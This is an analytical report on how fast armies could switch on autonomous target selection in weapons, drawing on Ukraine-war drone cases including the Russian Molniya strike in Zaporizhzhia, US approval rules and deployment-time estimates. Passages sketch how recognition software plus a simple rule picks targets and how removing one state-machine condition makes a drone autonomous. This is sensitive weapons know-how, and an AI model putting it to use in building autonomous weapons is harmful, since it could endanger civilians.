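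CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models on new combat data because both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage. The study doesn't give an interval between updates. Molloy describes innovation cycles of weeks for drones in general, but not for guidance software specifically.

Retraining is relatively quick because the models are small. Ukrainian companies train them for narrow tasks on limited sets of pictures, which also lets them run on cheap chips.

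CSIS gives a time for only one update, to Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train the model. The full response takes longer, because the team must then train the model and update all the listening stations remotely. Zvook is also easier to update than a drone, since its stations stay in one place and send in their detections within seconds. An attack drone's targeting software needs more testing than Zvook does, because a mistake could kill the wrong people rather than cause a false alarm or a missed warning.

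A defence ministry team called Avengers has made some of that testing easier. It keeps a set of test pictures that it doesn't use for training. For a particular tank, these include different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. A model's mistakes on these pictures help show how well it will work in unfamiliar scenes. Approved companies can also train their models on ministry footage that matches their own drone's camera and altitude. They can then retrain a model much sooner than companies that have to collect and label their own footage.

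However, a change in the fighting can make the pictures out of date. In 2022, the team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, far fewer Russian vehicles used those roads, and the models became less useful. The team had to switch to drone footage, which showed vehicles at different sizes and from different angles.

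### Fitting the computer and changing its program

The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a guidance kit about the size of a bar of soap. Integrating it with a new drone model takes from several weeks to a month because each model needs manual adjustments. On fixed-wing drones, the manufacturer also has to balance the weight and decide where to put the camera. Factories then need a computer for every drone they build, which is why Auterion's orders took months to fill.

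Updating the software on drones that already have the computer avoids nearly all of this work. If loading and checking the new software took 15 minutes per drone, 100 technicians working eight-hour days could update 50,000 drones in 16 days. The factory could install it on new drones immediately. Training pilots would add little delay, since CSIS reports that they can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

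The software's development time depends on how much of it already exists. In early 2025, The Fourth Law was already testing automatic targeting, one of five steps in its plan for full autonomy. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR in October 2026 that this kind of technology can let a drone choose a target on its own. However, the head of the company's test team said that people select the targets for its drones.

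In early 2025, ZIR's software could already recognise infantry, trucks, tanks and several other kinds of target, and the company was working on drones that would find and attack targets by themselves. ZIR had much less software left to write for such drones than a company whose software can only follow what the pilot marks. But its list of target types also includes civilian cars and minivans, which soldiers use too. The software would therefore need to do more than recognise a minivan before it could decide whether to attack it.

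## Russian Molniya drones that choose their own targets

Ukrainian companies were still developing drones that find and attack targets by themselves when Russia began using such drones against Ukrainian cities, according to Ukrainian officials. They say a Russian drone whose software chose its target killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, about 14 km from the front, on 6 July 2026. The New York Times published their account on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence.

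The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia makes in large numbers from foam and plywood. Russian engineers had already tried self-targeting on another drone, the V2U. The move from the V2U to the Molniya is the closest thing to a measurement from this war of how long it takes to add autonomous target selection to a mass-produced weapon.

### The V2U loses its modem

On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its findings on the V2U, a drone that Russian forces were then using on the Sumy front. The agency said the drone's key feature was its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer sold for robots and machine vision, on a Chinese circuit board.

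The drone also had a two-way connection over the LTE mobile phone network, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. A person could therefore have watched the flight and sent commands. The agency's description of the drone's abilities doesn't establish who chose the target on any particular flight.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes a 100-gigabyte drive and a laser range finder that helped the drone follow the terrain when Ukraine jammed satellite navigation.

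CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, while those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication. But in February 2026 Ukrainians found a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem, which lets an operator control a drone through other drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026).

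It is unclear when a V2U first chose its own target. CSIS describes a reported attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. If the software made these decisions, Russia was using autonomous target selection more than a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike. But the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have ordered the change.

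The New York Times gave a later date, reporting that Russia had tested self-targeting on the V2U for several months before May 2026, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). On some of those flights, a person still picked the target and the software controlled only the final approach.

### The same idea on a cheaper drone

Volunteers designed the Molniya in garage workshops, and the first reports of its use in combat date from May 2024. The Russian government then paid to expand production. CSIS puts the drone's initial cost at about $300.

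Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that by October 2025 some Molniyas could lock on to a target automatically. The software provided terminal guidance by following a moving shape that stood out from its background, but it did not identify whether the shape was a tank or a tractor.

To choose a target, the drone also needed software that could tell one kind of object from another, and a computer powerful enough to run it. The V2U already had both. Its software reportedly used YOLOv5, a freely available program that draws a box around each object it recognises in a picture, with a label and a confidence score. Engineers can retrain it on labelled pictures of whatever they want it to find. A simple rule can then select a target. For instance, if the program labels two objects as propane tanks, with confidence scores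 of 80 and 45 per cent, the drone could steer towards the first.

Test flights of AI-guided Molniyas began in May 2026, DroneXL reports. The first public sign came on 1 July, when Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna, had hit a Ukrainian site. He took this as evidence that Russia had been using the V2U to train its neural network, according to the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews. In a second post on 3 July, Beskrestnov said Russia was now using such drones in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (24 Канал). DroneXL gives 3 July as the date of his first report.

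On 1 July he said target search, navigation and strikes would soon be fully autonomous. On 7 July he said Russia was already using AI on ordinary Molniyas "on all fronts" and that they could find and attack targets, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). He may have seen more wreckage in the meantime, but he didn't say how many of these drones anyone had found.

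### The strike on 6 July

Ukrainian officials believe people chose the petrol station and software chose what to hit there. Before launch, the operators loaded a route and pictures of the ground along it, which the drone could use to stay on course, much as the Geran-4 does. Near the petrol station, the software would look for objects it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks, and steer the drone towards one.

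The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. On its way to the tanks, it failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

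None of the accounts explains why the drone hit the wall. The navigation software may have put it slightly off course, or the drone may have detected a tank beyond the building and flown straight towards the tank. A program can be good at recognising tanks without being able to avoid buildings. A pilot watching the video might have steered round the building or abandoned the attack.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. There may have been earlier cases. Discussing the V2U in 2025, Beskrestnov said that a drone had attacked a crowd at a market, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, but no one could tell from the drone's hardware alone who had chosen the crowd.

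### What the wreckage proves

Investigators found no antenna for communicating with an operator, which is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone or could call it off. The missing antenna isn't evidence that software chose the target, because an ordinary autopilot can fly to stored coordinates without a radio.

The drone's Jetson Orin computer was powerful enough to recognise objects. But a drone without satellite navigation also needs a capable computer to compare its camera's view with stored pictures, so DroneXL goes too far in arguing that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for one. The terrain images on the computer show that this drone was equipped to navigate that way. Even without an antenna, it could have been flying to a point that a person had marked on a map.

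The code is the only evidence that distinguishes between these explanations. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted and that its code showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. A drone flying to a fixed point doesn't need to recognise a propane tank. If the officials described the code correctly, the best explanation is that the drone selected targets autonomously in some way.

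Even so, the target recognition program stored on the drone's computer may not have been in use on that flight. The crash also removed the most direct evidence. If the drone had turned away from the centre of the petrol station and hit a tank, its path would have suggested that it had recognised the tank. Because it hit a wall on the way, it could have been following either kind of program.

It is also somewhat unclear which drone supplied the evidence. Some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two of these, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in each. Meduza notes that wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. Part of the case therefore depends on whether that drone was the same as the others.

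A flight log would settle most of this if it recorded when the software recognised an object and when the drone changed course. Specialists could also run the recovered program on pictures of petrol stations, parked lorries and houses to see which ones it mistakes for targets. They could do neither if Russia encrypted the computers on later drones. They would still find a computer and no antenna in the wreckage, but that fits both explanations, and they couldn't read the code.

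### Choosing a petrol station and choosing a tank

Even if the officials are right about the code, people made much of the decision on 6 July. They picked one petrol station, and the software picked an object inside it, which is arguably closer to choosing where to aim than whom to attack. DroneXL reports that Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute holds a similar view. He regards the drone as a tool that people program in advance and train with simulations to find particular things.

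Local air defence officials said the tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. Recruitment offices are an odd choice for software that recognises kinds of object, because they look much like other buildings. The drone would presumably need pictures of a particular office or directions to its address. A person would then have chosen the individual target and the software would only have to find it, which isn't autonomous target selection as defined here.

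In an interview summarised by Gwara Media (2026), Beskrestnov described a much freer use, in which an operator can send the drone in some direction and tell it to attack the first warehouse it detects. The operator doesn't know which warehouse that will be, so the software selects the target.

The same program might do both jobs. The operator would only have to give it a larger area to search, which could be as quick as changing a setting. But the risk of hitting the wrong thing would grow with the area. Suppose the software mistakes something else for a propane tank in one view out of 100, and its mistakes are independent. It would have about a 5 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in five views around a petrol station, and about an 87 per cent chance in 200 views while crossing a city. A program that works tolerably well at one petrol station may therefore be useless, or much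 more dangerous, when searching a whole district.

### The sources and their interests

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. They have the wreckage, but they also have reasons to stress the danger, because Ukraine wants stricter controls on electronics that reach Russia and more help with air defence. The evidence also reflects badly on Ukraine's own defences, since jamming no longer works against a drone that uses no radio or satellite signals. This makes it less likely that they invented the evidence, but they could still be exaggerating.

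Many news outlets covered the strike, but most retold the same article, so their agreement adds little to the original evidence. For example, CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both credit The New York Times.

Most claims that these drones are widespread come from Beskrestnov. He examines wreckage and asks soldiers to report unusual finds to him, so he probably hears of new designs early. These reports could also make rare drones seem common, because soldiers are more likely to report an unusual Molniya than an ordinary one.

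Ukrainian officials have also disagreed about whether the Nvidia computer makes a drone autonomous. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian Major General Klochkov had described the MS001, a version of the Shahed with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, as identifying targets on its own. But in July 2026 Beskrestnov still called AI targeting on Shaheds "only a matter of time". The two men may have meant different functions, but their disagreement is a reason not to count every drone with this computer as autonomous.

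Nvidia is the only company to have confirmed part of the evidence. It looked at the newspaper's photographs and said they showed a Jetson Orin. The Insider reports that Nvidia denied selling the computers in Russia but said they were widely available from resellers and that it couldn't track each one. Nvidia had nothing to gain from supporting Ukraine's account, so its confirmation is valuable, but it covers only the hardware.

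The accounts of the strike include no response from the Russian government. Russian media have mostly repeated Ukrainian claims. On 1 July the state-funded outlet Life.ru presented Beskrestnov's first report as a sign of progress in the Russian defence industry. On 4 September Lenta.ru quoted his statement that Russia was actively using Molniyas loaded with details of particular buildings and equipment. Both articles depend on Beskrestnov, so neither is independent confirmation.

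### How long the change took

The time between starting work on the autonomous Molniya and the strike depends on what counts as the start:

| Start of the count | Time until the strike of 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| First reports of Molniyas in combat, May 2024 | About 26 months |
| Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, 9 June 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
| Report of Molniyas with automatic lock-on, October 2025 | About 9 months |
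| First test flights of AI-guided Molniyas, May 2026 | 5 to 9 weeks |
| First public report of a Molniya without an antenna, 1 July 2026 | 5 days |

The commonly quoted two months is the time from the first Molniya tests to the strike. In that time, the Russians flew an existing kind of software on a new airframe. The figure is plausible because the Ukrainian company ZIR needs up to a month to fit its simpler guidance kit to a new drone model. But the Russians must have done some of the work before the first test flight, and nobody outside Russia knows when they started.

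The two months also leave out nearly all the time spent developing the software. Russian engineers had to collect or simulate pictures, train the program and find its mistakes on the V2U. The similar computers suggest, but don't prove, that the V2U of June 2025 had an early version of the same software. If it did, nearly 13 months is a safer minimum for the whole effort.

This is not a response time either, because no public source says when anyone decided to remove the control link. Russia had a reason to do so as soon as Ukraine began jamming the link. The strike is an arbitrary end point, because the drone missed. An earlier Molniya may have chosen and hit a target without killing anyone or leaving readable wreckage.

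Russia saved time by testing in combat. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so that they could correct them. Russia found out that the drone can't get round a building by using it over a city, where three people died; most armies would want to find that out on a test range. A military that insisted on finishing its tests first would need longer than two months, even with the same software and drone.

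### How many Molniyas have the computer

The coverage time is unknown because nobody has published a count of Molniyas with the Jetson computer. Beskrestnov said in July that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month, apparently of every type. If one in 100 of those had a Jetson, that would be 300 a month, enough for 50 groups of six. If half had one, it would be 15,000 a month. Both figures are compatible with his public statements.

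The total is uncertain. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. Production may have grown enormously since then, or the two figures may measure different things.

Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor said Russian drones had hit the city's petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people, but the figure doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones.

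Cost and supply probably limit how fast Russia can add the Jetson Orin computer to more Molniyas. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, so adding one could double the price of a basic $300 Molniya. Russia also has to buy each one through resellers. A Jetson from a Russian S-71M cruise missile was made in March 2025, long after Western export restrictions began, so Russia can still get them.

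The Molniyas' new ability therefore required new hardware as well as new software. The older terminal guidance needed much less computing power, so Russia couldn't have made the Molniyas already in storage choose their own targets just by sending out a new file. Teaching Molniyas that already have a Jetson to recognise another kind of target would require new training pictures, some testing and a new file, but no new parts.

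### Developments since August 2026

In September Beskrestnov, by then advising President Zelensky, said Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline". Gwara Media reports that he thought Ukraine had started using AI to search for targets before Russia did and had prototypes of its own, but that Russia had expanded its use much faster, though he again gave no numbers.

Russia has continued to build Molniyas that people control. Some had received mesh modems by early 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine, and in July Beskrestnov said that Russia was using Gerbera drones to help control others. On 23 November he showed a new reconnaissance Molniya with a petrol engine, a better camera and a mesh modem, 24 Канал reports. A reconnaissance drone needs a link to send back what it sees, so the modem isn't evidence that Russia has given up on autonomous attack drones. "Molniya" now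 covers several different weapons, so a count of Molniyas would include some that don't choose their own targets.

Ukraine is also testing systems that select targets independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in an interview published on 31 July that Ukrainian forces were trying them out in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from the attacks in Crimea.

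## How long it would take to switch on autonomy across a force

Russia took between five weeks and 13 months to put self-targeting software on the Molniya, depending on the start date used, and nobody outside Russia knows how many of the drones have it. Most of the wartime cases have similar gaps in the evidence. Response times in the table start from the earliest date the evidence supports, which is often after someone first noticed the problem.

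| Case | What changed | Response time | Coverage time | Slowest step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Clock calculation in the main program | 15 days to reach Dhahran | Unknown | Delivery, 10 days | Strong: government audit |
| Patriot, 2025–26 | Program, to counter missiles that turn late | Unpublished; work continued after 9 months | Unknown | Probably learning how the missiles manoeuvre | Weak: officials' remarks |
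| F-35 threat data, 2022 | One radar in the mission data file | Probably under 11 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Fair: the unit's commander |
| F-35 software 30R08 | Operational flight program | Over 45 months from first flight, unfinished | Not begun | Testing and repairing faults | Strong: Pentagon test office |
| Starlink, 2022 | Unpublished fix for jamming | About a day after press reports | Unknown | Unknown | Fair: one official |
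| Starlink, 2026 | List of approved terminals | 8 days from the train strike | Hours | Deciding, then collecting serial numbers | Good: ministry notices and soldiers |
| JDAM-ER and GLSDB bombs, 2023–25 | Guidance and internal parts | About 3 months and nearly 10 months | Unknown | Unknown | Fair: leaked assessments and unnamed sources |
| Geran drones, 2023–26 | Antennas, modems and navigation | Usually months | About 19 months for phone modems | Probably designing and supplying parts | Fair: wreckage |
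| Russian FPV firmware, 2024–25 | Control link | Unknown; updates every 2 to 4 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Fair: one detailed military article |
| Ukrainian fibre-optic drones, 2025–26 | Cable instead of radio | About 5 months to first demonstration | 20 months to reach 70 per cent in the National Guard | Production | Good: delivery figures |
| Swarming on Skynode computers | New function | Still to come 10 months after launch | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: company statements |
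| Molniya, 2026 | Target selection and a new computer | 5 to 9 weeks from first test flights | Unknown | Probably developing the software | Fair: Ukrainian officials |

Only three of the 12 rows have a coverage time. One is for a list on SpaceX's computers, and the other two are for new parts. The most important figure for an autonomy estimate is the time an army needs to load a new file onto a whole stock of weapons. No public case gives that time, so it has to be calculated.

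In cases where the steps can be dated, programming was rarely the slowest one. Delivering the Patriot fix took twice as long as analysing the fault, writing the correction and releasing it. SpaceX blocked the Russian terminals within a day once Ukraine had made its decision and collected the serial numbers. RAND's estimates for mission data are a partial exception, since writing the file was the longest step on average.

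How long a change takes depends mainly on what has to be modified, and much less on how large the change is. SpaceX changed a central record in hours, while a technician needs minutes with each drone to load a file. Factories need months to supply new parts, and certifying a new program for a crewed aircraft can take years. The Patriot correction was tiny, but it still had to be delivered to Saudi Arabia.

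### How often American programmes release software

A finished change may have to wait for the next release. If problems arise at random times and engineers release software once a year, the average wait is six months. With a release every six weeks, it is three weeks.

Few American weapon programmes have come close to the faster schedule. The Consulting Report's *GAO Report Shows Slow DoD Software Development* summarises an older survey of 42 major programmes, six of which updated their software at least every six weeks. Others took from three months to more than a year. The summary is a little unreliable, since it later lists only three programmes at the faster pace.

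Programmes that adopt commercial software methods don't necessarily match commercial speed. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 51 programmes reported using modern methods meant to deliver software quickly in small steps. Only three used the Pentagon's special procedure for buying software, which the defence secretary had made the preferred route in March 2025. Major programmes took more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, but that average includes designing and building entire ships and aircraft, so it is a poor guide to how long an update takes.

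The B-52 bomber's new radar, a design that some fighters already use, is a more useful example. The Air Force originally planned to integrate 25 of the radar's capabilities but dropped five after costs rose. Officials told GAO that the radar already had those five and that a later programme could integrate them. They are close to latent functions, yet the Air Force left them unused because connecting them to the rest of the aircraft would have taken too much time and money.

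The Pentagon is trying to speed up programming. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that new guidance took effect on 8 September. Faster programming would help most with functions that have not been written yet. It would have saved at most five of the 15 days in 1991.

### Who has to approve a weapon that chooses targets

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Pentagon's head of research for the first and its head of acquisition for the second.

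Both reviews also apply when the military modifies a weapon that wasn't autonomous, so a remotely piloted drone with new targeting software would need them even if its hardware hadn't changed. The reviewers check, among other things, the test results, the legal review, the training, and that operators have a clear procedure for turning the function off.

The directive partly defines what counts as choosing a target. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, the weapon can attack tanks in that formation without counting as autonomous. An operator who tells it to attack any tank of a certain model hasn't selected a target, because a model isn't a specific group of tanks.

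Latent functions are harder to classify. A weapon with both an operator-controlled mode and an autonomous mode needs the senior reviews, but the directive's flow chart exempts a weapon that the military intends to use only against targets an operator has selected. The Pentagon could therefore buy drones with excellent cameras and powerful computers without a senior review, as long as it didn't intend them to choose targets. If it later decided to let them choose targets, the reviews would start then, when the drones were already in depots.

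Some autonomous weapons need no senior review. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks and target equipment rather than people. The Phalanx naval gun fits that description.

Changes made after the initial combat-realistic tests need further testing. Suppose a drone's software moves through four states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. A programmer could make the drone autonomous by letting it go straight from tracking to attacking, perhaps by deleting one condition. Under the directive, however, changing how a system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

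The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, so approval could take only one signature. The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate testing requirements, so as worded, those would still apply. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

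The length of a normal review is unknown. The directive sets no deadline, and Pentagon officials have declined to say which weapons have gone through the process or when, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Experts told Breaking Defense that the directive's 2023 version had made approval easier by clarifying the steps, and the arms control campaigner Mary Wareham said it was "not a policy of self-restraint."

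The rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July Tan described the update as still pending. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had asked how the Pentagon would prevent harm to Americans and allies if it rewrote the policy on a "compressed" timetable.

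Congress might also write the current process into law. A Senate committee's draft, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would do so and add criteria for testing, though its passage was uncertain. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the weapons worked against realistic enemies. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could make testing slower or less thorough.

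### Adding up the steps

To switch on autonomous target selection, a military has to develop the software, test and approve it, and then distribute and install it. The total time is the sum of these steps if each waits for the one before, but if they overlap, it depends mostly on the longest. The software can run only on weapons with a suitable camera and computer, so an army with a million drones and 50,000 guidance computers could use it on only 50,000 drones.

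The four estimates below combine figures from the wartime cases with guesses, which are labeled "assumed". They are meant to show which inputs matter, and the actual figures for an army could differ by a large factor.

### Networked weapons with a latent function

Suppose a force has 10,000 drones, each with a satellite terminal and tested targeting software that is switched off. Suppose also that headquarters takes a day to issue the order and engineers take two more days to release the change in stages. If 60 per cent of the drones have power and a connection, 6,000 can choose their own targets after three days.

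Drones in unpowered storage take longer to update. Assuming a tenth of those not yet updated connect each day, reaching 95 per cent of the force takes another 20 days, or 23 in all, compared with three if every drone were already connected. The total time therefore depends far more on the share of drones in storage than on the speed of the network. That share matters less to the fighting if crews update each drone just before launch.

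The decision to switch on autonomy could take longer than everything else. The Starlink cut-off came two years after Fedorov warned that it would be catastrophic. A government might hesitate just as long over autonomy if it feared hitting its own troops, but it might decide within hours if it were losing a war.

Armies could also put the autonomy in the software that assigns targets to drones. CSIS argues that such software should itself count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. Ukraine's Delta system already combines information from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors. If a system like this began choosing targets and sending them to drones that could act on them, a change on its servers would affect every connected unit at once, without anyone loading a file onto a drone. Drones that had lost their link would not receive the targets.

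### Drones with guidance computers, loaded by hand

Switching on autonomy across 50,000 drones that already have guidance computers, as many as in the Shrike order of July 2026, would take about five days. This assumes one day to issue the order to update, two days to send out the file and instructions, 10 minutes per drone to load and check the new software, and 500 technicians working 10 hours a day. Loading and checking takes 8,333 hours of labour, and the technicians supply 5,000 hours a day, so they finish in about 1.7 days.

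| Minutes per drone | With 500 technicians | With 100 technicians |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 days | 8.3 days |
| 30 | 5 days | 25 days |
| 60 | 10 days | 50 days |

Even the slowest combination takes less than two months. But the calculation is based on technicians being spread evenly, with one for every 100 drones. At 10 minutes per drone, a depot with 5,000 drones and 10 technicians would need more than eight days, while a front-line unit with 20 drones would finish in a morning.

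Preparing the software could take much longer than loading it. If the army already has similar software on another drone, adapting it might take two months, roughly the upper estimate of the time between the first AI-guided Molniya flights and the strike. Assuming a month of testing, the total would be a little over three months. If the army has nothing to adapt, the 13 months between the first Ukrainian description of the V2U and the strike are a better guide, and the total would be more than 14 months. Tripling the number of technicians would save about a day in either case.

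The time needed also depends on how quickly troops use up drones. Suppose nobody updates the 50,000 old drones, the factory loads the new software onto every new one, and troops use the oldest first. If they fly 200,000 drones a month, as Ukraine did in 2025, the old stock lasts about a week, so updating it by hand would hardly be worth the trouble. At 5,000 a month, the old stock lasts 10 months, and updating it by hand saves nearly all of that time. A peacetime army barely uses its stock, so it would have to update almost every drone.

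Ukraine's actual rate is probably higher now, since CSIS refers to hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Troops would use guided drones at that rate only if most of their drones had computers.

### Drones without computers

Auterion's 2025 order called for 33,000 guidance computers in about five months, or about 6,600 a month. If deliveries continued at that rate, equipping 50,000 drones would take about 7.6 months. Installing the computers would add little time. If each drone took an hour, the same 500 technicians could finish in 10 days, and they could do most of the work while computers were still arriving.

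Software development can overlap with these deliveries too. An army that needed three months to adapt and test its software would finish well before the last computers arrived, so the total would still be about eight months. This is the only force for which having the software ready in advance might save no time.

An army that flies 200,000 drones a month and receives 6,600 computers a month for them can equip 3.3 per cent of the drones. It will never reach full coverage at that rate, because each computer is used only once. Production would have to grow thirtyfold, which would take about 19 months at an assumed growth rate of 20 per cent a month, or three years at an assumed 10 per cent.

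Nineteen months is close to the 20 months that fibre-optic drones took to spread through Ukraine's National Guard, though it is slow compared with firmware, which changes every few weeks in this war. A supplier with several factories could start from a much higher rate than 6,600 a month. That figure is also a low starting point for Ukraine as a whole, because the country has other makers of guidance systems, whose output is unpublished.

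### Crewed aircraft and missile systems

Suppose an air force wants 300 fighters to launch missiles that choose their own targets. This example assumes that the missiles already have the necessary sensors, that writing the new program takes a year, and that the senior reviews happen during testing. RAND's interviewees estimated that testing new F-16 software takes between nine months and two years. If 20 teams then load the program at three days per aircraft, loading all 300 takes 45 days.

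The total is between about 22 and 38 months. Writing the program in advance saves a year, but the air force still has to test it. If the air force has also finished testing and approval, only the six weeks of loading remain. The F-35's 30R08 software shows that testing can overrun even the pessimistic figure.

A crew can switch on autonomy quickly if its weapon already has a suitable automatic mode. A Phalanx crew can select automatic fire in moments because the Navy developed and tested that mode long ago.

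| Force | With software tested and approved in advance | Without that preparation | Longest step without preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 networked drones with the function aboard | 3 days for connected drones, 23 days for 95 per cent | About 8 weeks for 95 per cent, with a month of testing (assumed) | Testing |
| 50,000 drones with computers | About 5 days | 3 months with similar software to adapt, 14 without | Adapting or developing the software |
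| 50,000 drones without computers | About 8 months | 8 months with similar software to adapt, 14 without | Supply of computers, or development |
| 300 crewed aircraft | About 6 weeks | Roughly 2 to 3 years | Testing, or writing the program |

Preparation makes converting drones with computers about 20 times faster in the milder case and more than 80 times faster in the other. Every change to the number of technicians or the loading time in the earlier table has a smaller effect.

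### Why a jamming fix is a poor model for autonomy

A two-week firmware cycle is a reasonable guide to how long the last steps of fielding autonomous target selection would take, since a technician would load targeting software with much the same laptop and cable as a new control-link program. It is a weaker guide to the earlier steps, which have less in common with a firmware update.

A pilot can usually tell within minutes whether a jamming fix works by checking that the drone keeps responding near the jammer. A drone that chooses its own targets can appear to work for weeks before it attacks an ambulance, and if it has no link to its operators, they may never find out.

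To be 95 per cent confident that software picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. At an assumed 50 test flights a day, that takes two months. If an army launched 10,000 of the drones a month, even software that was wrong only once in 1,000 attacks would attack 10 wrong targets a month on average.

Testers can work much faster with recorded video. Three thousand clips of 10 seconds each last just over eight hours, and a computer can process many at once. But testers can use only scenes that somebody filmed, and they can't tell from clips whether the drone will fly into an apartment building on its way to the target, as the Molniya did in Zaporizhzhia.

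Switching on autonomy risks friendly fire, which fixes for jamming mostly don't. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and civilian pickups, so recognising a vehicle isn't enough to tell whose it is. The software would need to know where friendly troops were, and that can change while the drone is in the air. One remedy is to give each drone a search area that commanders have cleared of their own soldiers, but someone has to plan those areas for every mission, and a software update can't do that in advance.

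Soldiers also need time to trust autonomous weapons. They soon give up on a weapon that keeps missing, and would presumably give up even sooner on one that attacked them. Armies also have to write doctrine and train commanders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new US command, which the defence secretary announced on 30 September 2026, is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A year is quick for a new headquarters, but it is far longer than any of the loading times above.

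Jamming fixes are also fast because a drone that crashes near every jammer is worthless, so an untested fix can hardly make it worse. The Russian programmers who removed the motor cut-off accepted some injuries on that basis. Adding autonomy to a piloted drone that already hits its targets is riskier, because poor software could reduce its success rate as well as kill the wrong people.

This last argument depends on the pilot staying connected to the drone. If jamming cuts off most drones, and fibre-optic cables are too short or too scarce, autonomous target selection becomes a way to counter jamming. Commanders would then compare it with a useless drone, and might accept software they would have rejected a month earlier. The Russians who removed the Molniya's antenna may have reasoned this way.

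### What an army can prepare in peacetime

An army can deal with every obstacle to autonomy before a war starts. It can film its own vehicles, photograph the enemy's, train and test its software, complete the legal review and practise with search areas. If it did this work in advance, the slow steps would be finished before the order came, and an estimate that includes a year of development after the war starts could be a year too long.

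American rules encourage part of this work. Before an autonomous weapon reaches troops, the Department of Defense requires evidence that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, but it also means engineers can quickly change the weapon's behaviour for other reasons.

Prepared software becomes outdated, as Ukraine's Avengers team found with its first models. An enemy can also add cages, nets or new paint on the first day of fighting. An army would have to keep retraining its software in peacetime, without the combat footage that makes retraining effective. It might be able to switch the function on in five days but then need several more weeks to make it work well. The five days matter for judging how soon an army could break a promise, while the additional weeks matter for judging how soon the software could help it win a battle.

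In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann warned of a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons officially under human control. They also thought states would find it difficult to hide large-scale development and testing of powerful autonomous weapons, especially if a treaty banned it.

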